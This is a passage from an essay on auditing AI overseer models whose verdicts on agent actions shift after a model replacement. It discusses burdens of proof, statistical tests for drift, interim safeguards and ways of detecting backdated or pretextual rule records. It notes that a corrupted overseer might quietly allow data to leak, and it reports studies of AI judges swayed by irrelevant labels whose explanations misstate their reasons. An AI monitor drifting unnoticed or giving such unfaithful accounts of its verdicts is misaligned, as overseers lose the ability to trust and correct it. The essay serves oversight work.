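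If people discover their criteria by judging cases, even an honest and careful operator can't record a new criterion before the judgment that reveals it. A missing record is then poor evidence of drift, because it could result from either a sound discovery or a careless change. More time would not necessarily help. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle, since people adapt them to the outputs they see and new outputs keep coming. They compare this to courts, where new cases keep raising new questions.

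The requirement could even make verdicts worse. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. An operator who must justify every departure from the snapshot has a similar reason to keep verdicts they no longer believe.

In another of the 12 invented cases, an agent pauses another team's test job because the job is about to fill a shared disk. The rule reads "Block changes to jobs the agent did not create." The snapshot blocks the pause and the current overseer allows it. The operator's engineers agree that pausing the job was right, but none of them had thought about such a case before, and none can say how full a disk must be before an agent may step in. The new verdict seems better, yet it counts as presumptive drift.

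This is a good argument against requiring a general rule in advance, but a weaker one against requiring some record. The people in the study learned from the outputs as they read them. An overseer with fixed weights and a fixed prompt doesn't, unless it keeps a memory of past cases. What people discover can affect its verdicts only if someone changes the overseer, for example by editing the prompt, adding an exception or retraining it, and that person can write down the reason.

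The participants were also deciding on their own standard. In the paused-job case, the verdict changed before any of the engineers had considered the question. They may now adopt the new verdict, but nobody had authorised it when the model was replaced.

The study also did not test whether the revised criteria were better than the original ones. Accepting "most" instead of "all" may have been sensible, or the participants may have lowered their standard after seeing a lot of mediocre output. An operator has reason to worry about the second possibility, because Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands much less often late in a session.

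### What newer grading tools add

The idea is still influential. *RubricCraft* (2026), on writing criteria for AI judges, names EvalGen as its closest precedent. Several recent tools also make it quicker to turn a judgment about one case into a written criterion.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed example, Attune, a system built to score large sets of documents. Attune compares documents in pairs, assigns scores, then derives criteria and rules that summarise them. Users can correct a score, edit a rule or describe a change in words, and the system turns each correction into a constraint on the next round of scoring. One expert, reviewing leases, objected to a contract with severe daily penalties and asked for all such agreements to get the lowest score. Attune turned this judgment into an explicit rule, which the expert accepted, so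 the rule came after the judgment but within the same session.

Attune's rules describe patterns in the scores. Chopra and colleagues warn that the rules are derived from a model's after-the-fact explanations and don't reveal what caused a score. An operator could adopt such a rule for future verdicts, but could not use it to prove why an earlier verdict had changed.

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) starts from the comments that experts write on individual pieces of work. A model uses the current criteria to predict these comments, compares its predictions with the real ones, and revises criteria that are too broad, miss a concern or don't make clear when they apply. Each prediction stays linked to the criteria behind it, so the model can identify which ones to change. An auditor could use the same link to help decide whether a new criterion came from the case that supposedly prompted it.

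*RubricArmor* (2026) adds a check on revisions to the criteria. After a model proposes new criteria, the system grades the same answer under the old and new versions, and a reviewing model reads both results. The reviewer is instructed that a changed verdict alone does not prove that the new criteria work. It must reject restrictions that the task doesn't support and changes that would exclude valid answers.

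People still have to decide what they want. In *iRULER* (2026), people alternated between improving a set of criteria and using it to revise an essay. One said creating the criteria helped clarify what to evaluate. Another said that judging the criteria and the essay at the same time felt like their brain was "splitting in two".

### Rawls, Hart and Dancy on rules and cases

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), the political philosopher John Rawls proposed testing moral principles against judgments about real cases. He would count a judgment only if the judge had looked into the facts, heard all sides, had nothing to fear or gain from the decision, and felt certain of it. Competent judges must also reach the same judgment about similar cases at other times.

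Rawls added that the judge must not reach the judgment by consciously applying a principle, because a judgment derived from a principle can't be a fair test of that principle. Once there are enough good judgments, the task is to find principles that would lead a competent person to the same result in every case.

Rawls later developed this into the method of reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that people revise principles and judgments in light of each other until the two agree. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls as saying that someone who finds a conception of justice appealing may revise their judgments to fit it. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that the agreement may not last, because new considerations can reopen the question.

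This supports letting a verdict revise a rule, but an overseer's own verdicts are poor evidence for a revision because the overseer reaches them by applying the written rules, and Rawls wanted to exclude judgments made that way. The engineers' view of the paused job would be better evidence, especially if several of them judged the case separately before rereading the rule, and none of them owned the job or needed the disk.

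The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a different reason why rules can't settle everything in advance. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars and buses, but it is less clear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor, because its makers never had to choose between a quiet park and the children's enjoyment. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of rules their "open texture". It arises because people can't foresee every combination of facts, and so haven't fully decided what they want.

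When an unforeseen case comes up, someone has to choose, and the choice makes the rule more definite. Hart thought that people who try to avoid this by fixing the meaning of every word in advance are deciding future cases "in the dark". *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts that Hart held that rules have clear central cases, while the legal scholar Lon Fuller disagreed, arguing that a rule's wording alone can never determine the outcome.

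Pausing a job may or may not be a "change" to it, so the invented case is borderline under its rule. If Hart is right, the new model did not understand the rule better, because the rule did not settle the case and somebody still had to choose. Hart wanted to leave such issues to an "informed, official choice", but replacing a model is not such a choice about shared disks.

Hart also thought that some conduct suits firm rules. A ban on killing works because few circumstances outweigh the reason for it, and the law can list most of them as exceptions. An operator could require written rules for sending out passwords, where good exceptions are rare, and allow more judgment about shared machines.

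Jonathan Dancy goes further than either Rawls or Hart. *Moral Particularism*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out stronger and weaker versions of his view. The boldest denies that there are any defensible moral principles. The version he tentatively calls the strongest defensible one allows that some may exist but holds that sound moral judgment doesn't depend on them, and that they are at best crutches a morally sensitive person wouldn't need.

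The main argument is that reasons depend on context. PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism* quotes Dancy's claim that a reason in one case may be "no reason at all in another", or may even count on the other side. An emergency surgeon gave a milder example in the tests of Attune, explaining that altered consciousness matters more in an alcohol overdose than in an injury. The surgeon wanted rules with many nested conditions, while a teaching assistant who graded essays preferred to add and subtract points.

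Critics ask how anyone could rely on a person who follows no principles. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ethics without Principles*, a review of Dancy's 2004 book, quotes his answer that we can generally rely on people to do what is right in the circumstances. A particularist can be predictable because she reliably responds to the reasons in each case. An auditor can't assume this of an AI overseer, however, because the audit is meant to find out whether it's true. People have long experience of one another, but an operator has no such experience of a model it installed last month. Even if good judgment doesn't need principles, the operator still needs evidence that the overseer's judgment is good.

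### Logging a reason for a single case

A defender of the documentation requirement can accept much of this. Dancy accepts that there are reasons in particular cases, though he denies that sound judgment depends on general principles. Without stating a rule for all jobs and disks, the engineers can write that pausing this job was right because the disk was about to fill, the job could resume without losing any work, and its owner did not answer.

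People can't always give their reasons. Shankar and colleagues found that some participants applied criteria they had never put into words, and one remarked that people "know a bad output when they see it". But people who can't state a reason can often answer questions about similar cases. If the engineers say they would have objected had the job lost its work, the auditor learns that the loss of work matters to their verdict.

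It's also unclear how far a reason for one case extends. If it applies only to that case, an operator will need a separate entry for every unusual verdict, which is impossible for an overseer that judges a million actions a month. If it extends to similar cases, it begins to work like a rule. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, makes the related objection to Dancy that a plausible form of particularism ends up close to the view that morality has general principles. Defenders of the requirement can welcome this, because a reason for one case then gives at least some guidance for the next.

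Courts have used past decisions to guide new ones for centuries, and some researchers want AI systems to do the same. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses a project that collects decided cases to guide a model's answers. The researchers argue that people can often agree on a particular case even if they can't agree on the principle behind it.

When a case is logged without a reason, an auditor can't tell which of its facts the next case must share. Hart describes the same problem in his comparison of rules and examples. If a father takes off his hat in church and tells his son to watch, the boy can't be sure whether it matters which hand his father used or where he put the hat.

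*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) describes a working example from content moderation, a system built at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network also known as RedNote. One model turns each new post into a structured summary that keeps the most suspicious passages word for word. A second model converts the summary into numbers, which the system uses to find the most similar posts in a library of decided cases. Each case has its own similarity threshold. If the new post meets it, the case counts as one vote for its label, and the label with the most votes wins. If the post meets no case's threshold, it goes to a human.

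The company changes the policy by relabelling cases in the library, without changing the models or their prompt. Suppose nine cases are similar enough to a post to vote on it, with five for "safe" and four for "low-risk". Relabelling one of the five as "low-risk" reverses the verdict. An auditor could trace the reversal to that label by restoring the old one and recounting the votes, which is much easier than finding out why a language model interpreted a rule differently.

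The researchers tested the system on 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women. A policy change altered the labels of 10,000 of them. Across both policies and all four risk levels, precision was up to 86.8% and recall up to 90.1%. People could hardly relabel 10,000 posts consistently without some general account of what had changed, so a system of precedents probably still needs rules behind it.

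Each case in the library also stores a rationale for auditors to read. The rationale doesn't affect the vote, so the system would give the same verdicts if the rationale were wrong or missing. An auditor would need a date and an approver for each case, but the description of what a case contains includes neither.

Under this reply, the log must therefore accept reasoned precedents as well as general rules as explanations for a changed verdict. A precedent record is a dated entry that gives the operator's decision in one case, the reasons for it, and the facts that made the difference. The table shows an invented example for the paused job.

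| Field | Precedent record |
|---|---|
| Case and verdict | An agent pauses another team's test job on a shared disk; allow |
| Reason | A full disk would have stopped everyone's work, and pausing the job cost nothing |
| Facts that decided it | The disk was almost full; the job was a test; it could resume where it stopped; its owner did not answer |
| Facts that would reverse it | The job serves customers; pausing it would lose work; the owner has refused |
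| Time and approver | Approved 3 September, 15:00; the head of engineering |
| Predicted verdict changes | None on other frozen cases |

A precedent should cover another case only if all the deciding facts are present and none of the reversing facts are. This makes it narrower than most rules, because the operator has considered only one case. If several precedents share a reason, the operator can write a rule and check that it gives the recorded verdict in each, much as Rawls proposed to test principles. Until then, the overseer may decide the next such case differently unless it sees the precedents in its prompt or learns them in training.

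The paused job still counts among the 12 remaining shifts, despite the precedent. The new model went into service in June, but nobody decided the case until September, so the verdict has documented authority only from September on. If later approval could explain an earlier shift, the operator could clear all 12 by thinking of a plausible reason for each.

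## How strongly an unexplained change should count as drift

In the invented example, 12 of the shifts that the new model caused are still unexplained. The strict rule treats each one as drift until evidence shows otherwise. An auditor could instead presume drift only when unexplained shifts are unusually frequent or follow a pattern. The auditor could also open an inquiry without presuming the outcome.

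| | Presume drift in every unexplained shift | Presume drift only above a set limit | Open an inquiry only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove what | The operator must show that each shift is legitimate | The auditor must show that the rate or pattern exceeds the limit; the operator must then explain it | The auditor must show that a shift is drift |
| What rebuts the presumption | For each case, a dated authorisation or evidence that the standard did not change | A legitimate cause that accounts for the rate or pattern | Nothing to rebut, but the operator must answer questions |
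| The overseer meanwhile | The old verdict applies, or a person decides | Normal use below the limit, human review of the affected actions above it | Continued use, unless the inquiry finds an urgent danger |

Research on changing AI judges, such as the studies by Li, by Zhang and Yang, and by Yang and colleagues, supplies evidence for this choice but does not argue for presuming that an unexplained change is drift. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026), which discusses AI judges that grade medical text, comes closest to a policy. It proposes tracking clinicians' disagreements with the judge over time. If these cross a threshold, they should trigger a review of the judge, its scoring guide, the system it grades and the mix of cases, in proportion to the risk. The review would not presume a cause.

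Under European Union law, too, a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment is a "substantial modification" only if it also affects compliance with the law's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose (*AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026).

### What the operator has to show

"Until evidence shows otherwise" doesn't specify how much evidence the operator needs. Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing some evidence from the burden of persuading the court. Under Rule 301 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, quoted in Sources of Proof's *Section 2.13 Federal Rules of Evidence Approach* (2014), a presumption in a civil case normally shifts only the burden of production. The other side can rebut it with evidence from which a reasonable jury could find the presumed fact untrue, according to *§ 5.05 Federal Rule 301*. On the usual reading, the presumption then disappears.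 Some states make presumptions stronger: under Indiana Courts' *Indiana Rules of Evidence* (2014), a presumption keeps its effect even after contrary evidence, and Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 302 Presumptions in civil proceedings* (1980) allows for presumptions that shift the full burden of proof.

Under the federal approach, a manager could end the presumption of drift by credibly recalling that they approved the verdict, and the auditor would then have to prove drift by other means. If the burden of persuasion shifted instead, the manager would have to convince the auditor, which is hard without a dated message or a second witness.

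*Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) argues for the heavier burden in copyright disputes over AI models. If a copyright owner shows that a model derives mainly from a source already ruled unlawful, the model would be presumed tainted. The developer would then have to prove that the model is clean, because only the developer has the training records. An operator also controls its rule log, which is a good reason to make the operator produce the evidence. But the copyright owner must first prove a link to known wrongdoing, whereas the strict rule requires only a persistent verdict shift and a gap in the log, which is weak support for a presumption that the operator can rebut only by persuading the auditor.

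Drug manufacturers work under a more moderate policy. When a medicine fails a laboratory test, a passing retest does not cancel the failure. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) lets a company discard the failing result only if it documents an event that can reasonably explain it, such as damage to a tablet in the laboratory. If the investigation confirms the failure, the company should reject the batch. If it neither confirms the failure nor finds a cause, the company must give the result "full consideration" and err on the side of caution.

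In an FDA example, a batch must test between 90% and 110%. The first result is 89.5%, and seven retests fall between 98.8% and 99.1%. If a thorough investigation finds nothing wrong in the laboratory or the factory, the company might still release the batch. An auditor could likewise record a verdict shift as unexplained and look at all the other evidence before deciding whether it is drift. The FDA also wants companies to fix the number of retests in advance, because inspectors have found some that kept testing until a sample passed. An operator could similarly rerun a case until the old verdict came back.

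### How likely an unexplained shift is to be drift

Suppose that 10% of all verdict shifts are drift, that 90% of drift goes unexplained, and that 20% of legitimate changes go unexplained too, because people forget to log them or had no rule to log. These rates are invented. Out of 1,000 shifts, 100 are drift, and 90 of those are unexplained. The other 900 are legitimate, and 180 of those are unexplained. An unexplained shift is therefore drift in 90 cases out of 270:

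P(drift | unexplained) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.09 / 0.27 = 1/3

It's easy to confuse the share of unexplained changes that are drift with the 90% of drift that goes unexplained. This mistake, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, is like concluding that most four-legged animals are dogs because most dogs have four legs. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) warn in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society, that lawyers and judges often make it.

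The answer moves a long way with the base rate, the share of all shifts that are drift.

| Share of all shifts that are drift | Chance that an unexplained shift is drift |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 20% | 53% |
| 50% | 82% |

The chance that an unexplained shift is drift also depends on how well the operator keeps its log. With a base rate of 10%, that chance rises from one third to two thirds if only 5% of legitimate changes go unexplained, and falls to one sixth if half of them do. A missing record is therefore stronger evidence of drift at a company that logs nearly everything. An operator that has just started keeping a log should expect most of its unexplained shifts to be legitimate, unless drift is common.

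If an unexplained shift has a one-third probability of being drift, a finding of drift would be wrong twice as often as right. Opening an inquiry requires much less evidence because it doesn't involve a claim about the cause. If an inquiry costs $200 and would prevent $5,000 of damage whenever the shift is drift, it is worth opening at any probability above 4%.

Temporary restrictions fall between the two. Let *p* be the probability of drift, *M* the harm from leaving real drift in place, and *F* the harm from restricting a sound overseer. A restriction is worthwhile if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*. When *p* is one third, *M* must be more than twice *F*. That is plausible for sending out passwords but not for reading documentation.

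The legal scholar Louis Kaplow makes a similar argument about courts in *Burden of Proof* (2011). He holds that the best standard of proof depends on weighing the harm that liability deters against the useful activity it discourages, and has little to do with whether guilt is more likely than not. The published version (2012) points out that doctors face the same kind of choice when they choose a treatment based on test results.

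An inquiry also changes the probability that a shift is drift. If one third of the 21 shifts caused by the new model alone were drift, seven would be drift. The reviewers cleared nine of the 21. If all nine were legitimate, then seven of the remaining 12, or 58%, would be drift. This is enough to suspect drift in any one of the 12, but five of them would still be legitimate.

### What a pattern adds

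The 12 shifts may be more informative together than separately. Suppose they had all moved from block to allow. If each shift were equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 would go the same way is 2 × (1/2)¹², or about 0.0005. This two-sided sign test counts both directions because 12 moves from allow to block would have been just as striking. In the invented example, the package installation moved from allow to block. If the other 11 all moved from block to allow, the test gives the chance of at least 11 shifts going the same way, which is about 0.006.

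Either figure is good evidence against run-to-run noise. If the snapshot and the current overseer differed only by noise, a change from block to allow would be as likely as the reverse. The test is weaker evidence against the new model simply making random mistakes. If the snapshot had blocked 90% of the frozen cases, about 90% of random mistakes would be changes from block to allow, and all 12 changes would go that way 28% of the time.

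The fact-check may also have created some of the pattern. If eight of the nine corrected verdicts had moved from allow to block, the original 21 shifts would have split 12 to 9, which could easily happen by chance. The auditor should therefore run the sign test before removing any cases.

Even a sound result does not show that the cause was illegitimate. Someone at the operator may have asked the provider for a less cautious setting when the new model arrived and forgotten to log it. This authorised change would move many verdicts in the same direction. Green and colleagues describe a ward for newborns in England where a rise in deaths led people to suspect the staff. A statistician worked out when the rise began, and a doctor recognised the date as the day the hospital had changed its supplier of milk formula. An auditor with intermediate snapshots can likewise find the version in which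 the verdicts changed, then check what else changed at the same time.

A shared cause also changes what a one-third chance of drift in each shift implies. If the shifts had separate causes, we would expect about four of the 12 to be drift. If a single cause produced them all, there would be a one-third chance that all 12 are drift and a two-thirds chance that none are.

Dependent cases weaken the test. If the 12 cases came from only four agent sessions, and cases from the same session always moved together, the auditor would have four independent observations instead of 12. The chance that all four would move the same way is 12.5%. The auditor can avoid overcounting by grouping dependent cases before the test.

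Testing more patterns also raises the risk of a false alarm. An auditor who checks 20 independent kinds of action at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one. Yang and colleagues corrected for this in 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions of AI judges, and only two differences remained significant.

Mistakes of this kind helped to convict Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse, of murdering patients. A witness calculated a 1 in 342 million chance of so many deaths during her shifts by multiplying the results of separate tests at three hospitals. This exaggerates the evidence, since even three unremarkable results of 0.3 multiply to 0.027. Green and colleagues report that the true chance may have been as high as 1 in 25. A court acquitted her in 2010.

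Researchers concluded that monitoring death rates would have raised the alarm about Harold Shipman, an English doctor who killed many of his patients, years before his arrest. But prosecutors built their case on other evidence, including altered wills and medical records. Similarly, a one-sided pattern in an AI overseer's verdict changes is a good reason to look for other evidence, such as an unlogged prompt edit or retraining on careless approvals.

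### The cost of each mistake

Li describes two ways for a product team to misread an alarm. The team can roll back a healthy product, or release a faulty one because someone dismissed the alarm as "just the judge". An auditor of an overseer faces a similar choice.

If the frozen cases are a random sample, 12 shifts in 1,000 correspond to about 12,000 shifts in a month of a million actions. Most of these may be harmless, but a leaked password or a deleted database can't always be undone. Wrongly lenient verdicts are also hard to notice afterwards, because people rarely complain about actions the overseer allowed.

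A limit on the number of unexplained shifts gives poor protection against such harm. If earlier audits averaged five unexplained shifts and the operator sets the limit at ten, false alarms will be rare, because an audit will reach ten only about 3% of the time when shifts are independent and nothing unusual has happened. But someone who corrupts an overseer so that it lets customer data go to one address might change the verdict on only a single frozen case, which a limit on the total would never reveal. An auditor who investigates every unexplained shift might catch it.

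Presuming drift too readily can also do harm. If a new model changed an overseer's verdicts as much as the paper reviewers' verdicts changed in Guo's study, the operator would have to justify more than half of them one by one, and might keep the old model despite its mistakes. A single inquiry into the replacement would make more sense.

Too many alarms also teach people to write whatever dismisses them. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, studied prescription warnings at two Saudi hospitals, where inpatient orders produced more than three warnings per drug. Doctors overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million warnings. For 37.7% of the overrides, they chose "no overridden reason selected" from a menu. The most common choice was "physician approved override", which only restates what happened. Staff typed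 their own explanation in fewer than 1% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

Two pharmacists reviewed 307 cases in which doctors overrode a warning, and judged 79% of the overrides appropriate. But for warnings about a newly recorded drug allergy, only 43% were appropriate, so doctors used to dismissing trivial warnings may have started dismissing serious ones too. Tidy written reasons can be just as unreliable. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides of drug interaction warnings inappropriate. The most common reason on file was "will monitor as recommended", which doesn't show whether anyone did the monitoring.

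An audit of 1,000 frozen cases produces far fewer alarms than a hospital does, and audit staff have more time for each one. The risk remains if every model update brings dozens of forms to fill in. An operator could reduce it by accepting "cause unknown" as an honest answer, keeping the inquiry open, and not holding the answer against the person who gives it.

### What happens to the overseer meanwhile

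An overseer is harder to set aside during an investigation than a suspect batch of drugs, which a company can keep in a warehouse, because agents keep working and something has to judge their actions. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that switching off a judge that blocks unsafe output may remove a safeguard. They advise teams to check the fallback before release and decide in advance what would trigger a rollback.

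Restoring the old model is the quickest option, if the operator still has it. In the invented example, doing so while keeping the new rules would reverse 29 of the 84 shifts. It would undo the 12 unexplained shifts and the eight that needed both the new model and the new rules, including the dangerous log file deletion. It would also bring back the nine errors that the new model had corrected.

The old verdicts may also be out of date. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a judge that never changes can still come to disagree with the people whose policy it applies, because users, policies and cases change. Going back to a snapshot doesn't fix this and may make it worse.

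A more selective measure is to run the old model alongside the new one, both with the current rules, and send their disagreements to a person. At the rate in the example, the models would disagree on about 29,000 of a million actions a month, before counting run-to-run noise. Reviewing these at one minute each would take roughly 16 hours a day. Reviewers would also tire, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done. Sending a person only the serious actions that the old model would have blocked would be much more manageable.

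If the operator continues as normal during the inquiry, it should at least have people check a random sample of the affected verdicts. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that has people label about 300 of its product's explanations every week. If the judge has drifted, the team revises its scoring guide, has someone review the new version before it goes into use, and keeps the old one so it can revert.

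Every interim measure needs an end date, or a temporary rollback can become permanent because nobody returns to it. By that date, someone with authority should adopt the new verdict or restore the old one, even if the cause is still unknown. Like the precedent for the paused job, that decision applies only from its own date. It also applies only to the overseer that the auditor examined. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) notes that when a provider changes a hosted model, earlier audit results no longer describe the model, and nothing in them shows that they have expired.

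### Whether stakes and direction should matter

The burden of proof should depend on the stakes. When a wrong verdict could cause serious or permanent harm, missing real drift does far more harm than a needless restriction, so the operator should have to persuade the auditor that the shift is legitimate. For routine actions, an inquiry is enough unless the number of shifts or their pattern exceeds the limit. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest a similar scale for the evidence needed to change clinical AI, based on possible harm, how many patients a change affects and how quickly staff can reverse it.

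The direction of an unexplained change is a poor guide to whether auditors should presume drift, because stricter verdicts can do damage as well as more lenient ones. They can block an urgent security update, for instance, or lead to leniency if frustrated users add broad exceptions or turn the overseer off. Direction is more useful for deciding what to do until the change is explained, because a person can usually release a blocked action later but can't always reverse one that has gone ahead.

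| Unexplained shift | Who bears the burden of proof | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Serious action, now allowed | The operator | Block it, or let a person decide |
| Serious action, now blocked | The operator | Keep the block, with quick human review |
| Routine action, now allowed | The auditor, unless the shifts exceed the limit | Continue, with random checks |
| Routine action, now blocked | The auditor, unless the shifts exceed the limit | Continue, and let users appeal |

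The operator should sort actions into serious and routine before the audit, since afterwards it would have a reason to call every awkward case routine. Some actions will be hard to classify. Pausing another team's test job sounds routine, but if the overseer blocks the pause and the disk fills up as a result, everyone's work stops. A person should decide such cases quickly while the inquiry continues.

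## Detecting records written afterwards or as a pretext

A rule-change record can match a verdict shift that the rule did not cause. Suppose the auditor in the invented example asks the operator about the 12 shifts still unexplained. A week later, in September, a record appears in the log for a third rule, Rule C, which allows agents to upload files to outside services that the company's security team has reviewed. According to the record, the head of security approved the rule on 20 May, and the provider applied it through a setting on the new model, which would explain why the overseer's written rules never mention it. Five of the 12 shifts are uploads that moved from block to allow, and the record covers all five.

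The replays can't refute this account, because they changed the model and its settings together. But the new model may be more lenient about uploads whatever its settings. The record would then match the five shifts equally well without explaining any of them.

Rule C's record is post-hoc, meaning someone wrote it after the verdicts shifted. That alone doesn't make it false. The table shows three things that might have happened.

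| Kind of record | What happened | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Honest late record | The head of security approved the rule in May, and an engineer forgot to log it until the auditor asked | Look for independent evidence of the May decision, and report the late logging |
| Sincere mistake | The engineer remembers discussing the setting and believes it explains the shifts, but the provider never turned it on | Keep the inquiry open and have the engineer correct the record |
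| Deliberate pretext | Nobody approved anything in May, and someone invented the decision to end the inquiry | Keep the inquiry open and recheck that person's other records |

An honest late record doesn't satisfy the strict rule, but proof of the May decision would rebut the presumption of drift. A record is pretextual if its stated reason did not cause the change. By this definition the engineer's mistaken record is also pretextual, although the engineer hasn't lied. An auditor who finds that a stated reason is wrong still has to find out what the record's author believed.

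A pretext can also be logged in advance, so that its date is correct and only the stated reason is false. For example, a manager might want uploads allowed because a sales contract depends on one service, but write in the record that developers need them for testing.

### Four checks, starting with the dates

An auditor can start with the dates, because checking them often doesn't require judging anyone's motives. The date typed into a log entry is weak evidence if the operator can edit the log. It's better if the operator sends the auditor, or an outside timestamping service, a fingerprint of each record as soon as someone approves it. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the record's text, and it changes if even one character does. The auditor can later confirm that the record existed when the fingerprint was sent and hasn't been edited since.

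A fingerprint doesn't show that a record is true. The records also need consecutive numbers, and the auditor must be able to ask for any record. Otherwise an operator could register several conflicting records and show only the convenient one. Rule C's record has no fingerprint from May, but it would be good evidence that the decision was real if the provider's own archive held an email from 20 May in which the head of security asked for the setting.

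Next, the auditor runs the five uploads on the intermediate versions of the overseer to check whether the verdicts changed before the rule did. Suppose the new model went into service on 12 June and the provider turned on the setting on 1 July. If the overseer was already allowing the uploads in June, the setting came too late to explain the shifts. Finding no earlier shift would prove less, because if the provider had introduced the model and the setting together on 12 June, either could have caused the shifts. The auditor could then ask the provider to turn the setting off and see whether the overseer blocks the uploads again.

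The third check is whether the stated reason fits the evidence the operator had at the time. Suppose Rule C's record cites a count of 60 blocked uploads to reviewed services. If some of those uploads happened in July, nobody can have relied on the count in May. The author may have replaced an old count with a better one, so the operator should keep every version of a record. Earlier drafts also show whether the reason changed while the decision stayed the same. This can be innocent, since people often need several attempts to explain themselves, but it is suspicious if the reasons are unrelated.

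Finally, the auditor checks whether the stated reason also applies to similar cases. If the overseer should allow uploads to a service because the security team has reviewed it, the same reason applies to every reviewed service. Suppose the team has reviewed 30 services and the verdict changed only for the one in the sales contract. The stated reason doesn't explain why the overseer still blocks the other 29. Some reviews may have been stricter than others, but then the record should have included that.

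### Testing the rule on fresh cases

The comparison of similar cases can be made into a numerical test. Someone who did not write the record and has not seen the new verdicts uses the text of Rule C to write 40 new cases that it covers and 40 near misses. For example, an agent might upload a test report to a reviewed service in a covered case, and a similar report to an unreviewed one in a near miss. The snapshot has to block all 80 cases, because a verdict can't shift to "allow" if it was already "allow".

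The auditor then runs the cases on the first version of the overseer that returned the new verdicts, because using the latest version could be misleading. If the verdicts shifted in June but the operator only added Rule C to the overseer's instructions in September, the latest version might follow the rule even though something else caused the shift.

The table shows two possible results, both invented.

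| | Covered cases that shifted | Near misses that shifted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine rule | 36 of 40 (90%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 82.5 points |
| Pretextual record | 22 of 40 (55%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 7.5 points |

In the first result, Rule C covers 36 of the 39 verdicts that shifted, so it describes the change well. The other three are presumptive drift because the rule excludes them.

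In the second result, the overseer allows about half of the uploads, whether or not anyone has reviewed the service. If the review made no difference, a gap of at least three cases between the two groups would still arise by chance about 65% of the time. The new model has probably become more lenient about uploads in general, which Rule C does not permit.

A smaller test can be enough when the difference is this large. Suppose the auditor uses ten covered cases and ten near misses, and decides in advance that a rule passes if at least eight of the covered cases and at most two of the near misses shift. At the rates in the table, the genuine rule would pass about 90% of the time and the pretextual one less than 1% of the time. The larger test gives a better estimate of how often the overseer now gets near misses wrong.

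From a failed test, the auditor can conclude only that the rule, as written, does not describe what changed. The failure doesn't prove that anyone was dishonest, because an engineer who believed that the setting was on would get the same result as someone who made it up. A real rule can also fail if the model applies it too broadly, as the new model did with Rule B.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the rule caused the shifts either. If the author studied the shifted verdicts before writing the rule, the rule may describe the drift well enough to predict verdicts on fresh cases, even though nobody had authorised the change. The auditor would then have to rely on the dates, which would show that the record was written after the shifts, and on the stated reason. Drift often has boundaries that nobody would choose on purpose. If a rule allows short reports but not long ones, or only reports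 in English, the auditor should ask why. A reason such as "agents need to share test results" doesn't explain either limit.

### Explanations written by models

The engineer filling in the "reason" field may be tempted to ask the overseer why it now allows the uploads. The answer will probably be fluent and may cite Rule C. If the answer is wrong and the engineer copies it into the log, the engineer will have recorded a false reason in good faith.

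Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested how much irrelevant labels affect AI judges. Five small open-weight models compared two summaries of the same document, chose the better one or declared a tie, and gave a short explanation. In most of the tests, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties, respectively.

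The researchers kept the summaries the same and changed only what the judge was told about them. There were five conditions:

- The judge saw no labels.
- One label attributed the first summary to a language model, and the other attributed the second to older software that extracts sentences.
- The two labels were the other way round.
- The summaries carried official-looking badges that meant nothing.
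- The judge first saw the reversed labels, gave a verdict, and then saw the original ones.

To measure the effect on verdicts, Tapwal and colleagues compared each labelled condition with the unlabelled one. Let *L* be the increase in the share of verdicts for the summary that the label favours, *O* the increase for the other summary, and *T* the increase in ties, with any decrease counted as zero. The measure is *L* / (*L* + *O* + *T*), so a score of 1 means that only the favoured summary's share increased. When the verdict stayed the same, they also measured how much the explanation changed and whether its language matched the label.

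All five judges scored 1 with the original labels. Gemma, for example, chose the first summary 540 times out of 1,000 without labels and all 1,000 times with them. When the researchers reversed the labels and then restored them, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. The results for reversed labels alone are hard to interpret because the paper describes them as showing almost no effect in one place and a strong effect in another.

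Explanations sometimes followed the labels even when the verdict didn't change. This happened in about 43% of such cases for Mistral, 25% to 35% for Llama, and at most about 10% for the other three. The explanations also seemed to change a great deal, by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, but those figures look too high. Anything above 0.5 means that the numerical representations of the two texts point in opposite directions, which would be strange for two explanations of the same verdict.

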